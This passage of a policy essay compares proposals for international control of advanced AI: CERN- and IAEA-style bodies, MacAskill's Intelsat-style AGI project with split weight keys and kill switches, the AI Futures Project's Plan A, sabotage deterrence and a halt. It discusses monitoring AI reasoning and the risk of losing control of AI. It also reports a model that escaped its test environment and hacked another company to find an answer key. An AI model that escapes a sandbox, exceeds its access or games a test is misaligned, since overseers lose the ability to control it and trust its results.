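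Brundage suggests dividing up the technical secrets so that no one person can leak them all. He worries that too much compartmentalization would make outsiders distrust the project, and if necessary he would rely on the project's greater computing power instead. CFG would put sensitive work in a central facility open only to trusted partners and spread the rest across Europe. CFG's plan is the most practical of the arrangements, partly because it starts with a small group of countries that already share a lot of sensitive research.

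### Votes, deadlock and authoritarian members

Hausenloy and colleagues do not say how MAGIC's members would vote, which is a large gap in a plan for a world monopoly. CFG's rules are more detailed. Each country would appoint one political representative to a board that hires and can dismiss the executive director. A country's voting power would depend partly on how much it had invested, and major decisions, such as building a much larger model, would need a supermajority. One group of independent experts would audit the laboratory's strategy and publish some of its findings, while another would advise on whether to train and release models. No outside body would formally oversee the board, so citizens would have to hold it to account through their own governments.

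The effects of deadlock, which critics of international bodies often worry about, depend on what happens when members can't agree. Suppose twelve countries are deciding whether to stop a risky training run, and each has an independent 70% chance of wanting to stop. They will stop it about 72% of the time if stopping requires eight votes, but about 99% of the time if continuing requires eight votes. Countries often vote in blocs, so the real difference would probably be smaller, but the default would still matter a great deal.

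An exclusive laboratory should require approval to continue, since a long deadlock would only delay its work. The same rule is riskier for a laboratory with rivals, because a member could use it to slow the laboratory down. Brundage warns that a country with a secret AI project might vote for delay to catch up. This is one of his reasons for giving some decisions to randomly chosen citizens, who would have no such project to protect.

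Authoritarian members are the harder problem. CFG could require members to respect democracy and the rule of law, but MAGIC can't be so selective, because its ban would fail if China stayed outside. If every country in the world joined and each had one vote, as CERN's members do, undemocratic governments would have roughly half the votes. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that many countries could join the ban while only a few took part in the most advanced research. This would protect the secrets, but the other countries would have to trust those few about what the laboratory was doing, and people living under authoritarian member governments would have no say.

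Excluding a hostile state would also work less well for an AI laboratory than for CERN. CERN's council suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. CFG proposes that members who steal technology or obstruct the laboratory should lose their votes, their access and finally their membership. CERN keeps its collider when a country leaves, but a country that leaves an AI laboratory may already have copied the model weights, and its scientists will remember what they learned. Expulsion would punish the country without undoing the damage, so the laboratory would have to be careful about whom it admitted.

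### A laboratory or an inspectorate

Instead of a laboratory, some supporters of international control want an agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear safety standards and inspects nuclear sites. One advocate argued in 2026 that a CERN for AI is a distraction. Governments might fund a new laboratory, the advocate argued, but it would be two or three generations behind the leading companies and would not make them any safer. A pause during which the leading companies merged would help, but their chief executives would never accept it. On this view, AI safety lacks enforcement and political will more than it lacks research, so governments should first agree on limits for all developers and then create an agency to check that developers comply.

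At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if every other company agreed to one. The journalist Robert Wright remarked that this was an easy promise to make, since nobody expected the other companies to agree. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) quotes Hassabis as saying it "was always my dream" for the best scientists to complete the last steps to AGI together, in an international equivalent of CERN. But he acknowledged that a pause would need the whole world to agree on some minimum standards, and that international cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment". If even a sympathetic chief executive of a leading company sees no way to begin, a merger into one international laboratory is probably not realistic in the next few years.

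An inspectorate faces the same difficulty, though less severely. Companies would keep their businesses, and Hassabis and Altman have both called for something like the IAEA. Amodei has called for enforceable limits. The historical case for agreeing on limits first is mixed. Countries signed a general convention on the ozone layer before they worked out detailed controls, but the IAEA opened in 1957, eleven years before countries signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it now verifies compliance with.

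The best reply to the charge of distraction is that inspectors need to know what to look for. Nuclear inspectors can measure uranium, and they know roughly how much of it makes a bomb. Nobody has a comparable test for whether an AI will obey its developers. Miotti wants companies to prove that their models are safe but admits that experts do not yet know how. Hausenloy and colleagues add that inspecting a finished model may be too late, because it could become dangerous during training. A public laboratory could develop the missing tests and train the people who would use them. It would not need the most advanced models to do this, so the objection that it would be several generations behind is much weaker.

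The laboratory would, however, need access to the companies' best models. Chatham House warns that a public laboratory would depend on companies choosing to share what they know unless the law required it. An inspectorate with legal powers could provide that access, while the laboratory could provide the expertise. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, finds several proposals that already mix features of the IAEA, CERN and other bodies, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) pairs an inspectorate with a US-led partnership of allies. If governments have the time and money for only one, though, the inspectorate seems more urgent, because companies are already building the models it would inspect and can do some of the testing research themselves.

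Miotti's proposed organisation, MAGIC, would build the most advanced AI and also decide how powerful everyone else's could be. It would be unwise to give one organisation both jobs. Each time MAGIC lowered the limit, it would extend its own monopoly, and other countries could never be sure whether it had acted for safety or in its own interest. Countries can believe the IAEA's inspectors much more easily because the IAEA has no nuclear weapons programme to protect.

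## An international company on the model of Intelsat

Intelsat, which built the first global satellite communications network, gave its members votes in proportion to their investment, whereas CERN gives every member state one vote. The United States held more than half of Intelsat's votes until 1973. In *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, MacAskill (2026) prefers Intelsat to the other historical models, largely because he doubts that the United States would join an AGI project in which it had less influence than it had in Intelsat.

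### Why the United States shared its satellites

The American government could have built the network alone. It had a large technical lead, and Comsat, the company Congress created to lead the work, raised $200 million in an oversubscribed share offering. According to Forethought's 2025 report on Intelsat, the government still committed to an international system, without consulting other countries and before it had a serious plan for running one.

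The United States wanted an international satellite network mainly for prestige. The Soviet Union had launched the first satellite in 1957 and put the first man in space in April 1961. The Americans were ahead in communications satellites, so President Kennedy promised Congress a global network in May 1961, in the same speech in which he proposed the moon landing. A jointly owned network would be better propaganda than one that Washington imposed on other countries.

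The government also disliked the likely alternative, a private monopoly. AT&T, which carried nearly all international calls from the United States, wanted to use satellites in medium orbits. These move across the sky, so a network needs many of them, as well as expensive ground stations to track them. AT&T also had little commercial reason to serve poor countries, where the government most wanted influence. Leading an international project let the government choose geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and work with simpler ground stations.

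The United States did need some help from other countries, which had to build ground stations or let Americans build them. Each country also had one vote in the international body that allocated the radio frequencies.

The negotiations were quick. Congress created Comsat in August 1962, and the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed interim agreements in August 1964. The Americans had kept the talks away from the United Nations, where the Soviet Union might have stalled them and poorer countries would have wanted equal votes. The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology. Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and reached every continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

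### Votes in proportion to investment

Each member had a quota, based at first on its estimated telephone traffic. Under the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966), the quota determined a member's share of the estimated $200 million cost, its share of ownership and its number of votes.

The United States started with just over 60% of the votes. Its share was so large partly because the formula also counted long-distance domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii. Members that joined later could hold no more than 17% in total, so the American share could not fall below 50.5%.

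A majority was enough for ordinary decisions, but fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets, launches and the choice of satellite, needed the votes of the largest member, the United States, plus another 12.5 points. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 points between them, so the Americans needed some European support. If the members had not agreed after 60 days, the requirement for some of these decisions fell to 8.5 points, and the Americans could go ahead without Europe if those three countries agreed. The Americans could not hold a valid meeting alone, because a quorum required 8.5 points from other members. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

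Members received satellite service, a return on their investment and free access to the system's inventions and technical data. They could also own their ground stations. Each member's companies could win contracts roughly in proportion to its quota, but only if they matched the best bids on quality, price and delivery, which European companies rarely could. By the early 1970s, the United States provided 52% of Intelsat's capital, while American companies received 92% of its spending.

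### How American control declined

The Europeans accepted these terms because the agreements were temporary. Both sides expected the American technical lead to shrink, which would give Europe a stronger position in the next negotiations. The United States mostly wanted control over the early decisions, especially the type of satellite, and was willing to accept less influence later.

The second round of talks began in 1969, and the definitive agreements took effect in February 1973, three years later than the members had planned. The agreements capped the American vote at 40%, regardless of how much the United States used the system, and ended Comsat's role as manager by 1979. They also created an assembly in which each country had one vote, and a procedure for approving separate satellite systems.

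The United States could have prevented all this. The UN Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* records that the new treaty needed approval from two-thirds of the members, together holding two-thirds of the quotas, and the Americans held more than a third of the quotas. The interim rules, which favoured them, would have stayed in force until they agreed. They gave up their majority anyway, which is probably the most encouraging part of this history for anyone who hopes a dominant country will keep such a promise.

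The Americans protected Intelsat's near-monopoly more aggressively. From 1965 they refused to launch communications satellites for potential competitors, and Europe had no suitable rocket of its own. France and Germany built an experimental satellite called Symphonie. Badenoch notes in *The unfinished Symphonie* that NASA launched it in 1974 on the condition that they not use it commercially. Airbus' *Bringing the world together with European telecommunications* quotes Hubert Curien, a former head of the French space agency, who thought the experience helped persuade Europe to build the Ariane rocket. Ariane first flew in 1979. Even close allies with a stake in the monopoly had started working on a way out of it. Regional satellites and undersea cables later took much of Intelsat's business, and it became a private company in 2001.

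### The design for AGI

MacAskill's plan, "Intelsat for AGI", dates from January 2026. He calls it work in progress, does not currently plan to continue this line of research, and expects many of the details to be wrong. Still, the plan is easier to test than most proposals for an international project because it is specific.

The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making advanced chips. Taiwan makes most of those chips, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to improve the chances that China will join later. Other countries and large companies could buy shares, but only countries could vote.

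| Owners | Share of equity |
| --- | --- |
| United States | 52% |
| Eight other founders together | 15% |
| Countries that follow the rules, whether or not they join | 10% |
| Later investors, including companies | 23% |

The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop the AI. Members would agree not to train frontier models outside it. Under the draft treaty, nobody in a member country could use more than 10²⁷ calculations to train a model unless the project approved and its inspectors checked that the model could not automate much AI research.

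MacAskill explains this narrower ban in Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*. He considers automated AI research the most dangerous capability because it could make everything else happen too fast. He wants companies to keep building AI for forecasting, policy advice and negotiation. Few companies can afford such large training runs, so inspectors could watch them all closely. One reader doubted that anyone could draw a clear line around AI that does AI research, which is a serious difficulty because a model that is very good at programming will also be useful for building other models.

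Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of all nine founding countries could use kill switches. If technically possible, the project would also encrypt the model weights so that nobody could use them without the agreement of six founders.

Most decisions would need a simple majority of votes, which the United States would have on its own. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. These decisions include which company gets the contract, what limits to put on the AI's goals, when to deploy a model and whether to release its weights. The central idea, according to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), is to give other countries real influence over a few decisions and let the United States run the project day to day.

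### What the United States could pass alone

Suppose the United States wants to deploy a new model. It needs the support of six of the nine founders, a two-thirds majority, so five allies must join it. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand agree, but the four chip-making countries think the model is unsafe, so the proposal fails with only five founders in favour. If Japan changes its mind, the proposal has the six it needs. Any four of the eight allies can therefore block a major decision by voting together, and the four chip-making countries are an obvious group to do it.

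The proposal also needs two-thirds of the votes, which is easier for the United States to reach than it looks because some of the equity carries no votes. If companies buy the whole 23%, and the 10% for countries that follow the rules doesn't vote either, only the founders' 67 points carry votes. The United States then has 52 of the 67, or about 78%. The table assumes that the eight allies have equal stakes of just under 1.9 points each, and that the United States seeks extra votes only from them.

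| Who votes | American share of votes | Allies needed for two-thirds of votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Founders only | 78% | None |
| Founders, and countries that buy the whole 23% | 58% | Five |
| Owners of all the equity | 52% | All eight |

The United States has two-thirds of the votes by itself unless countries outside the founding group hold more than 11 points of voting equity. When it does, the only restraint on it would be a requirement that a certain number of founders agree. MacAskill's summary of the plan includes that requirement, but his draft treaty omits it and requires only two-thirds of the votes. Under the draft, the United States could sometimes make every major decision alone, including amending the treaty. The omission is probably an oversight and easy to correct, but most of the allies' power depends on that requirement.

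The other members together hold at most 48% of the votes, so they can block major decisions but cannot pass anything without the United States. This works well for deployment, where a deadlock keeps a doubtful model off the market, but badly for enforcement, which is also a major decision. If the United States broke the rules, it could veto its own punishment.

The list of major decisions doesn't specifically include starting a new training run or using a model inside the project, though the members would have to agree, by a two-thirds vote, on a safety policy for development. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain gains most of its advantage from models it uses only internally. If internal use counted as an ordinary decision, the United States could order it without asking anyone, so the allies would be wise to insist on adding internal use to the list.

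### A monopoly with several owners

MacAskill wants the project to have at least a temporary monopoly on AGI so that it can slow down at the most dangerous stage. He thinks being able to pause for even a few months could be hugely valuable. A monopoly would also make the weights easier to protect and let the project postpone or ban dangerous uses.

To get far enough ahead that it could later slow down, the project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. This would bring AGI sooner, but MacAskill argues that an extra month will be worth more once AI can help with safety research, because people will then be able to do far more of it. The argument depends on the project using its lead to slow down, since otherwise the larger training runs would only make the danger arrive earlier.

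His other aim is to stop the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) gives a deliberately simple calculation. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the leader of a democracy would try to turn the project into an autocracy. If a takeover needed four such leaders to cooperate, and their intentions were independent, the chance would be 0.2⁴, or 0.16%.

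This calculation should use the number of leaders whose cooperation the plotter needs, not the number of members. A plot that required a major decision would need six leaders, but one that required only ordinary decisions would need only the American president, and the chance would again be 20%.

Leaders' intentions are also unlikely to be independent. The same war or economic crisis could bring authoritarians to power in several democracies, and weaker allies might go along with an American president out of fear. If there were a 5% chance of something that made all four cooperate, the total chance of their cooperating would be about 5%, more than thirty times higher than if their intentions were independent. A commenter on the note added that citizens of different democracies may divide along the same political lines, which would leave the coalition with a single point of failure.

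Even so, 5% is much better than 20%. In the two-probability model, if every attempt succeeds, *a* would be 0.8 for an American project and about 0.95 for the coalition. If the American project had a 0.9 chance of keeping control of its AI, the coalition would do better overall if its own chance were above about 0.76. The coalition could therefore be noticeably more bureaucratic and still be safer.

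In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (Wiblin, 2026), MacAskill described another way in which several countries could make a takeover less likely. They would have to write the AI's principles together, and each would want those principles to forbid helping an American president overturn the constitution, because a dictator in Washington would threaten them all. This is a better argument than the one about the number of leaders, since it holds even if most of the leaders are selfish. It also gives the allies something specific to demand before they invest.

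Wiblin said that some readers had called the plan dystopian. MacAskill conceded a "huge tension" between the plan and his general support for spreading power, and said that concentrated power was his main worry about it. He defended the plan mostly as an improvement on a purely American project, which he thinks would be the likely alternative if governments were ready to create an international one. This defence gives little reason to merge companies that would otherwise remain separate and well regulated, an arrangement that Hadshar and Davidson tentatively prefer. MacAskill has also become more hesitant about the plan since he first wrote it, because he now thinks it more likely that AI progress will speed up only moderately and that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment.

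### If the project becomes a world government

*AGI and World Government*, a Forethought note that MacAskill and Hadshar also published in January 2026, makes a more ambitious argument for why the project's ownership matters. By default, the project's governing board would decide what principles the AGI follows and what it does when they are unclear. If AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the board would in effect be a world government, because it would control a system that could automate nearly the whole economy, build an army and disarm other countries without bloodshed. The board could choose to share that power, but nobody could force it to.

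MacAskill and Hadshar don't claim that this will happen. It would take AI progress that was very fast, lasted a long time and stayed inside one project. But they think it plausible enough to affect the design, and that it makes five features more desirable than they would otherwise be:

- *Government leadership.* Nobody designed company boards to hold political power. The government would probably take over a successful private project anyway, in a hurry and without its allies.
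- *Several governments.* If one became authoritarian, the others could resist.
- *Democratic members.* A worldwide democracy would be fairer, but the United States would probably refuse to join it. In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the army would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the coalition.
- *Temporary rules.* People will understand the problem better later, when they have advanced AI to help them.
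- *Fixed votes.* If votes followed population, a country could gain power by creating millions of digital citizens.

MacAskill and Hadshar add that countries outside the project should receive large benefits and believable promises that it will respect their sovereignty.

They think a company is the leader least likely to become a world government, because its own state can step in, and a group of governments is the most likely, because it would have more military power, control the whole chip supply chain and face fewer opponents. Their argument therefore implies that a coalition would make a world government more likely but less dangerous. With invented numbers, if an American project had a 25% chance of becoming a world government, and that government then had a 20% chance of becoming an autocracy, the risk of worldwide dictatorship would be 5%. For a coalition with chances of 50% and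 5%, the risk would be 2.5%. The coalition's risk is lower in this example, but that advantage would disappear if its members were a little less independent than they seemed.

The temporary rules draw most directly on Intelsat, and they may be the hardest feature to copy. The draft treaty requires a permanent agreement within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes first. If superintelligence arrived a year after AGI, the members could be renegotiating four years too late. The United States gave up its majority in Intelsat while its technical lead was shrinking and Europe was learning to build its own satellites. After AGI, whoever controlled the project would probably have a growing lead, and a promise to share power would depend much more on goodwill. The members should probably settle the permanent voting rules before AGI exists, even if that slows the first negotiation.

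### Restraining a member with 52%

The allies can't outvote the United States, so the plan relies on physical controls. MacAskill wants to prevent the American government from seizing the data centres once they have produced AGI.

Splitting the key to the weights among the nine founders is the most promising of these controls. One method is Shamir's Secret Sharing. In its simplest form, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis. Two points are enough to draw the line, but someone with only one point learns nothing about the secret, because any number of lines pass through that point. The founders would use a more complicated curve that takes six points to draw. Each founder would hold one point, so any six could recover the key, but five could not.

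Splitting the key would give the allies more power than their votes do, because six of them could recover it without the United States and run the model on the half of the computers outside American territory. But the split key protects the weights only in storage. A data centre has to decrypt them to run the model, so American soldiers who entered a data centre in Texas might find a working copy. Chips that keep the weights secret from the building's owners would help, but they would have to withstand a government with physical access and plenty of time.

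Kill switches would work only if the allies noticed a seizure and acted before American engineers disconnected the switches, and turning off a machine doesn't destroy copies already made. MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept the switches at all. He credits Lukas Finnveden with an alternative in which each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy its own if others broke the agreement. The United States might find this easier to accept because nobody else could destroy American chips, but for the same reason it would do less to restrain the United States.

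All these controls, like the allies' leverage in Aschenbrenner's coalition, are strongest before the project succeeds. Once the United States had a superintelligence on its own territory, losing the computers abroad would matter much less.

### Leaks and excluded countries

A reader of Forethought's Intelsat report objected that a project with many countries could hardly keep its technology secret, which might be reason enough to reject it. The reply was that the project would have few members, who would have to meet strict security standards and would have less reason to build or publish their own AI. Some spread of the technology might even be good, because it would keep power from becoming too concentrated.

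The reply is reasonable, but it gives up part of what made Intelsat attractive, which was that members received all the technical data. Members of the AGI project would get pieces of a key and a share of the profits, but they would have to trust the Americans and their contractors about most of what happened inside the project. To vote intelligently on whether a model was safe, an ally would need its own experts with full access to the model, which brings back the conflict between oversight and secrecy that the Harrises describe.

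To keep other countries out of the race, the project would let them buy access to its AI, trade in AI products and receive some of its profits, provided they trained no large models without permission and did not attack members. Countries that did not meet these conditions would lose all AI-related trade. The project would set aside 10% of its profits for those that did, dividing half equally among them and half in proportion to population. China would receive about 1% of the project's total profits.

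This is a very small reward for giving up a chance at superintelligence. In the earlier example of a rival deciding whether to race, racing was worth 18 to a country with no shares, while staying out with a 1% stake in the leader would be worth only 0.9. The rule that racers lose their shares does make racing less attractive. The rival in Bostrom's version kept its 20% stake while racing and still preferred to race. If it lost the stake by racing, racing and staying out would be worth the same.

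China could buy a stake of that size from the 23% for later investors, since the plan invites it to join and sets no limit. But China would then have more votes than the eight allied founders combined. Under the draft treaty, which doesn't count founders, the United States and China could make any major decision over the objections of every other democracy. MacAskill is reluctant to give authoritarian countries much formal power, so the treaty would need to separate profits from votes, as Bostrom's share classes do.

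An excluded country that expected the project to become a world government would have little to lose. It might steal the weights, neglect safety to catch up or bomb the data centres. The project's promise to respect the country's sovereignty would be as hard to enforce as the one Aschenbrenner offers his outer tier. Letting the country inspect the project, even without a vote, might reassure it more than a larger share of the profits would.

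### Why the United States would join

The United States needs its allies' money less than the plan suggests. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, and that the largest American technology companies would spend about $670 billion on such clusters in 2026. If the international project cost $1 trillion, the eight allied founders would contribute $150 billion, which is less than three months of those companies' spending at that rate.

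Researchers and chips are better reasons for the United States to accept partners. Talented foreigners, and some Americans, might be more willing to work under tight security for a coalition than for one president. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that are currently irreplaceable in producing advanced chips, and Japan, South Korea and Germany supply other essential parts. MacAskill thinks these countries could promise the project priority, or threaten to withhold equipment or sell it to China. They would be taking a considerable risk, because most depend on American military protection.

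The 52% also gives the United States a reason to join. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal review, suggests that weighted voting makes powerful states more willing to join but that members comply less with the decisions. The United States stayed out of the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, after failing to get weighted votes. With a guaranteed majority in the company, it would give up little control over ordinary decisions and gain partners who had agreed not to compete.

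How much it would give up for those partners depends on what its leaders believe about AI. If they see AI as another technology like electricity, they will probably see no need to share control of it, though they might want help with the costs. If they expect superintelligence within a few years, they will take threats from allies more seriously, but they may also want to keep the technology for themselves because it is so powerful. MacAskill thinks an international project is more likely in the second case, but that the first case is more likely to occur.

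This creates a timing problem for the allies, because American leaders may not see why they should share control until they no longer need the allies' equipment. MacAskill's suggestion that the other democracies form a coalition before approaching Washington therefore makes sense even if the rest of his plan changes. The coalition could agree on the founders' veto, the AI's principles and the terms for supplying chips, and have an offer ready when an American government became interested.

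## Plans that trust no single leader

MacAskill's coalition would need kill switches and split keys because one of its members would be much stronger than the others. *AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, aims to stop anyone from gaining such an advantage.

The group distrusts whoever might win a race to superintelligence. It expects the winner to have only a small lead and to give up none of it for safety, so humans would probably lose control of the AI. If a company somehow kept control, a handful of people, or just one, would command the world's only superintelligences for some months. These two outcomes are roughly the endings of *AI 2027*. The group guesses that the heads of the leading companies know this and keep racing because each thinks the others would be worse. That guess may be unfair, but the group's argument barely depends on it, because a company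 with entirely honest leaders would face the same race.

In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo argues that nobody can really control AI even now. His example is an OpenAI model that used unknown software flaws to break out of its test environment, then hacked another company, Hugging Face, to look for an answer key.

### A deal between governments that expect cheating

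In the story, the American and Chinese governments make a deal in 2029, a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived. Large-scale AI research stops for about six months. It then resumes under limits that both countries raise together, until AI reaches the level of the best human experts in the mid-2030s. Development then pauses while huge numbers of these AIs work on alignment. Superintelligence follows in 2040, though the pause could last longer if alignment remained unsolved.

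In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the text, calls the deal "trustless", meaning that each side should benefit even if it expects the other to cheat whenever it can. The two governments would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which is feasible because few companies design them and few factories make them. They would then look for existing chips. Most are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant produces, and sales records would help trace the rest. The group thinks governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. The chips would go to licensed data centres, where each country's inspectors could check what the other was doing.

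Each country would regulate its own companies, with no world regulator, but everyone could see what those companies were researching. The AI Futures Project gives an example set in 2031, in which a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning on the job. Such an AI would be very profitable but could pick up dangerous abilities after passing its safety tests. Chinese regulators approve of the work, but American regulators want to ban it. The American president calls Xi Jinping, they bargain and threaten, and both countries eventually ban it.

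A supplement, *AI 2040 transparency plan*, describes how outsiders would see the research. Companies would do it in data centres separate from those that serve customers. Anyone could ask for the code, the experimental results or the AI's written reasoning, and could buy computing time to test the newest models. Only the model weights, some of the training data and a few other details would stay secret. To prevent theft of the weights, each research data centre could send out only about one megabyte of data per second, and a public database would keep a copy of everything that left.

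At that speed, copying a two-terabyte model out of the building would take 23 days, and copying a thousand-terabyte model would take almost 32 years. The limit therefore protects very large models extremely well but is fairly weak protection for smaller ones, which would depend more on somebody noticing the leak in the public records.

### Why spreading AI would cost less safety

Merging rival projects ends the race but concentrates power. In Plan A, governments end the race by limiting everyone's speed, so the companies don't have to merge. This limit resembles the common rule in Gan's model, but it also binds foreign rivals, which that model leaves out.

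For example, AI could reason in ordinary language, as Safer-1 does in *AI 2027*, or in strings of numbers, which might be more efficient but would be much harder to monitor. In a race, each company has to explore the second method in case a competitor does. Under a verified deal, they could all give it up and use more computing power to reach the same level of ability. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a co-author of the plan, calls this extra computing power a "safety tax" and says that being able to accept it matters more than the length of the slowdown.

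Open research would also reduce the temptation to cheat, because rivals could copy a new method as soon as its inventor used it. Companies that had fallen behind could catch up by buying enough chips and following the published methods. The co-author expects the industry to end up looking like car manufacturing, with many suppliers in many countries.

Openness is also meant to restrain governments. If only officials could inspect an AI company, Kokotajlo warns, a president might secretly order it to make its AI loyal to him in a constitutional crisis. If training records were public, rival companies, academics and foreign governments could check them for such an order. He does not think this would be enough to stop a president determined to become a dictator.

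In the two-probability model, if slower and more open development raised each of the three racing projects' chances of keeping control from 0.85 to 0.97, the chance that all three would keep control would rise from about 0.61 to 0.91. With accountability at 0.9, the chance of a good outcome would be 0.82, about the same as for the careful, accountable single project in the earlier example.

However, Plan A would allow dozens of companies to reach the frontier. If 24 companies each had an independent 0.97 chance of keeping control of their AI, the chance that all of them did would be only 0.48. Each would need a chance above 0.996 for the group to do as well as the three companies. Shared safety methods would help by making failures less independent, but a flaw in a shared method would affect every company. The AIs would also watch one another, and an AI that escaped might face many others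 still under control. To spread AI this widely, the plan probably needs this protection to be effective.

Openness has other drawbacks. Companies would lose much of their commercial reason to do safety research, since competitors could copy that too, and the co-author suggests subsidies or temporary patents to compensate. Published algorithms would also help anyone running a secret project. The group therefore considered two less open arrangements and made rough guesses about each.

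| Arrangement | Who could see the research | Algorithmic progress that would leak | Safety-relevant information that would reach the public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total research transparency | Almost anyone | 67% | 90% |
| Filtered transparency | Auditors and researchers, who release redacted reports | 47% | 40% |
| Algorithmic security | Auditors and researchers who cannot leave or send messages out | 14% | 0% |

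The group prefers the most open arrangement because it fears bad regulation more than secret projects. If the guesses are about right, filtering the information would deprive the public of more than half of what it would otherwise learn and prevent less than a third of the leaks, so the loss would outweigh the benefit. The strictest arrangement would stop most of the leaks, but everyone else would have to trust a few isolated auditors, whom a company or a government might corrupt.

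### Data centres as hostages

A long slowdown creates a new danger because the world keeps building chips, which would make a runaway burst of AI research faster if the deal collapsed. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* estimates the effect from the group's own figures. Computing power would grow about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. Every tenfold increase would make the burst about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, the burst would be 25 times faster than without the deal, and a year of progress would take two weeks. In 2040 it would be about 600 times faster, and the same progress would take less than a day.

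The AI Futures Project's solution is "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would put its new data centres in Mongolia, where China could easily reach them, and China would put its own in Canada. The chips would also need regular permission messages from the rival country to keep running. If the deal failed, the new data centres would soon be gone, and both countries would fall back on smaller stocks of chips, in roughly the same proportions as before the deal. A co-author hopes that each country would destroy its own machines rather than let the other capture them, so that no bombs would fall.

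Forethought's main doubt is whether governments would carry out the punishment. Fear of retaliation, which discourages a first attack under nuclear deterrence, could discourage the punishment here. If China destroyed American data centres because the United States had cheated, it would expect to lose its own. It would then be left with its stored chips, which would give it only a tenth as much computing power as the United States, whereas under the deal it would have had more than half as much by 2040. To prevent the United States from rebuilding, China would have to destroy chip factories and robots too, and if the United States replied in kind, both countries would lose most of their physical economies.

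Suppose, with invented numbers, that China has a 90% chance of detecting a US violation in time, a 90% chance of being able to destroy the data centres and a 50% chance of deciding to do it. The United States would then lose its data centres after only about 40% of violations. Perfect detection and weapons would raise this only to 50%, so better technology can't do much for a government that is unwilling to act.

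Others worry that governments would act too readily. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that such exposed and valuable targets could invite a surprise attack or be destroyed quickly during a false alarm. He also objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient land rather than as countries with their own interests. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on LessWrong, adds that radar can detect a missile launch, but only experts, who often disagree, could judge whether AI research was about to get out of control. Both worries could be justified, since a government might hesitate over an ambiguous violation and still panic in a crisis.

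Forethought suggests starting the other way round, by freezing the supply of chips and letting algorithms improve slowly. This would be riskier in some respects, because algorithms leak more easily than chips and the resulting AI might be harder to understand. But governments that changed their minds could build more data centres later, whereas under Plan A they would have to demolish existing ones. Forethought is unsure which approach is safer overall, so it seems wise to begin with the one that is easier to reverse.

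### Sabotage or a complete halt

A plan can avoid relying on any single leader without such an elaborate treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper from March 2025, assumes that states will sabotage any rival AI project that threatens their security. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. A government might begin with a covert cyberattack on a training run and, if that failed, bomb the data centre. A state that expected this response would have much less reason to seek a decisive lead. States would still compete in other ways and would try to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists.

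The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement, from November 2025, would halt dangerous AI development. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit how much computing power anyone could use to train a model, and ban research that brought superintelligence closer. Because members would not trust one another, they would track AI chips and check what the chips were used for. People could keep using safe, existing AI, and development would resume only when it could proceed without catastrophic risks.

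| | Plan A | Deterrence by sabotage | Halt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What states would have to do | Open up their AI research, limit its speed and put new data centres within a rival's reach | Spy on rival projects and be ready to cripple them | Stop large training runs, ban dangerous research and let others track their chips |
| Whether AI would keep improving | Yes, slowly, with a long pause at expert level | Yes, unless a rival intervenes | No, until it is safe |
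| What others must trust them to do | Keep a complicated deal for about ten years | Judge threats correctly and avoid a war | Keep a simpler deal for as long as safety takes |

Deterrence by sabotage requires the least cooperation, and it could begin without a treaty. Its weakness is that each government decides alone when a rival has gone too far. The rival would have strong reason to hide its progress, so governments would decide with poor information. If foreign governments don't feel threatened, sabotage also does little to stop a leader from using AI against his own citizens.

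Kokotajlo is sympathetic to a halt and would much prefer it to a race. A halt would also spare people the upheaval of Plan A, in which only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37. He still prefers Plan A, mainly because deals break down. A new president might abandon a halt after a few years, before anyone had made much progress on alignment.

One of the plan's co-authors estimates that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of collapsing or seriously deteriorating within ten years. If that risk stayed the same each decade, a deal would have a 25% chance of surviving for 20 years and about a 12% chance of surviving for 30. Alexander notes that the last American–Russian nuclear arms treaty expired in 2026 and that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. These are good reasons to doubt that a halt could last for generations. But if governments also stopped making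 AI chips during a halt, its collapse would be less dangerous than Plan A's, because there would be far fewer chips to race with.

### What the authors expect

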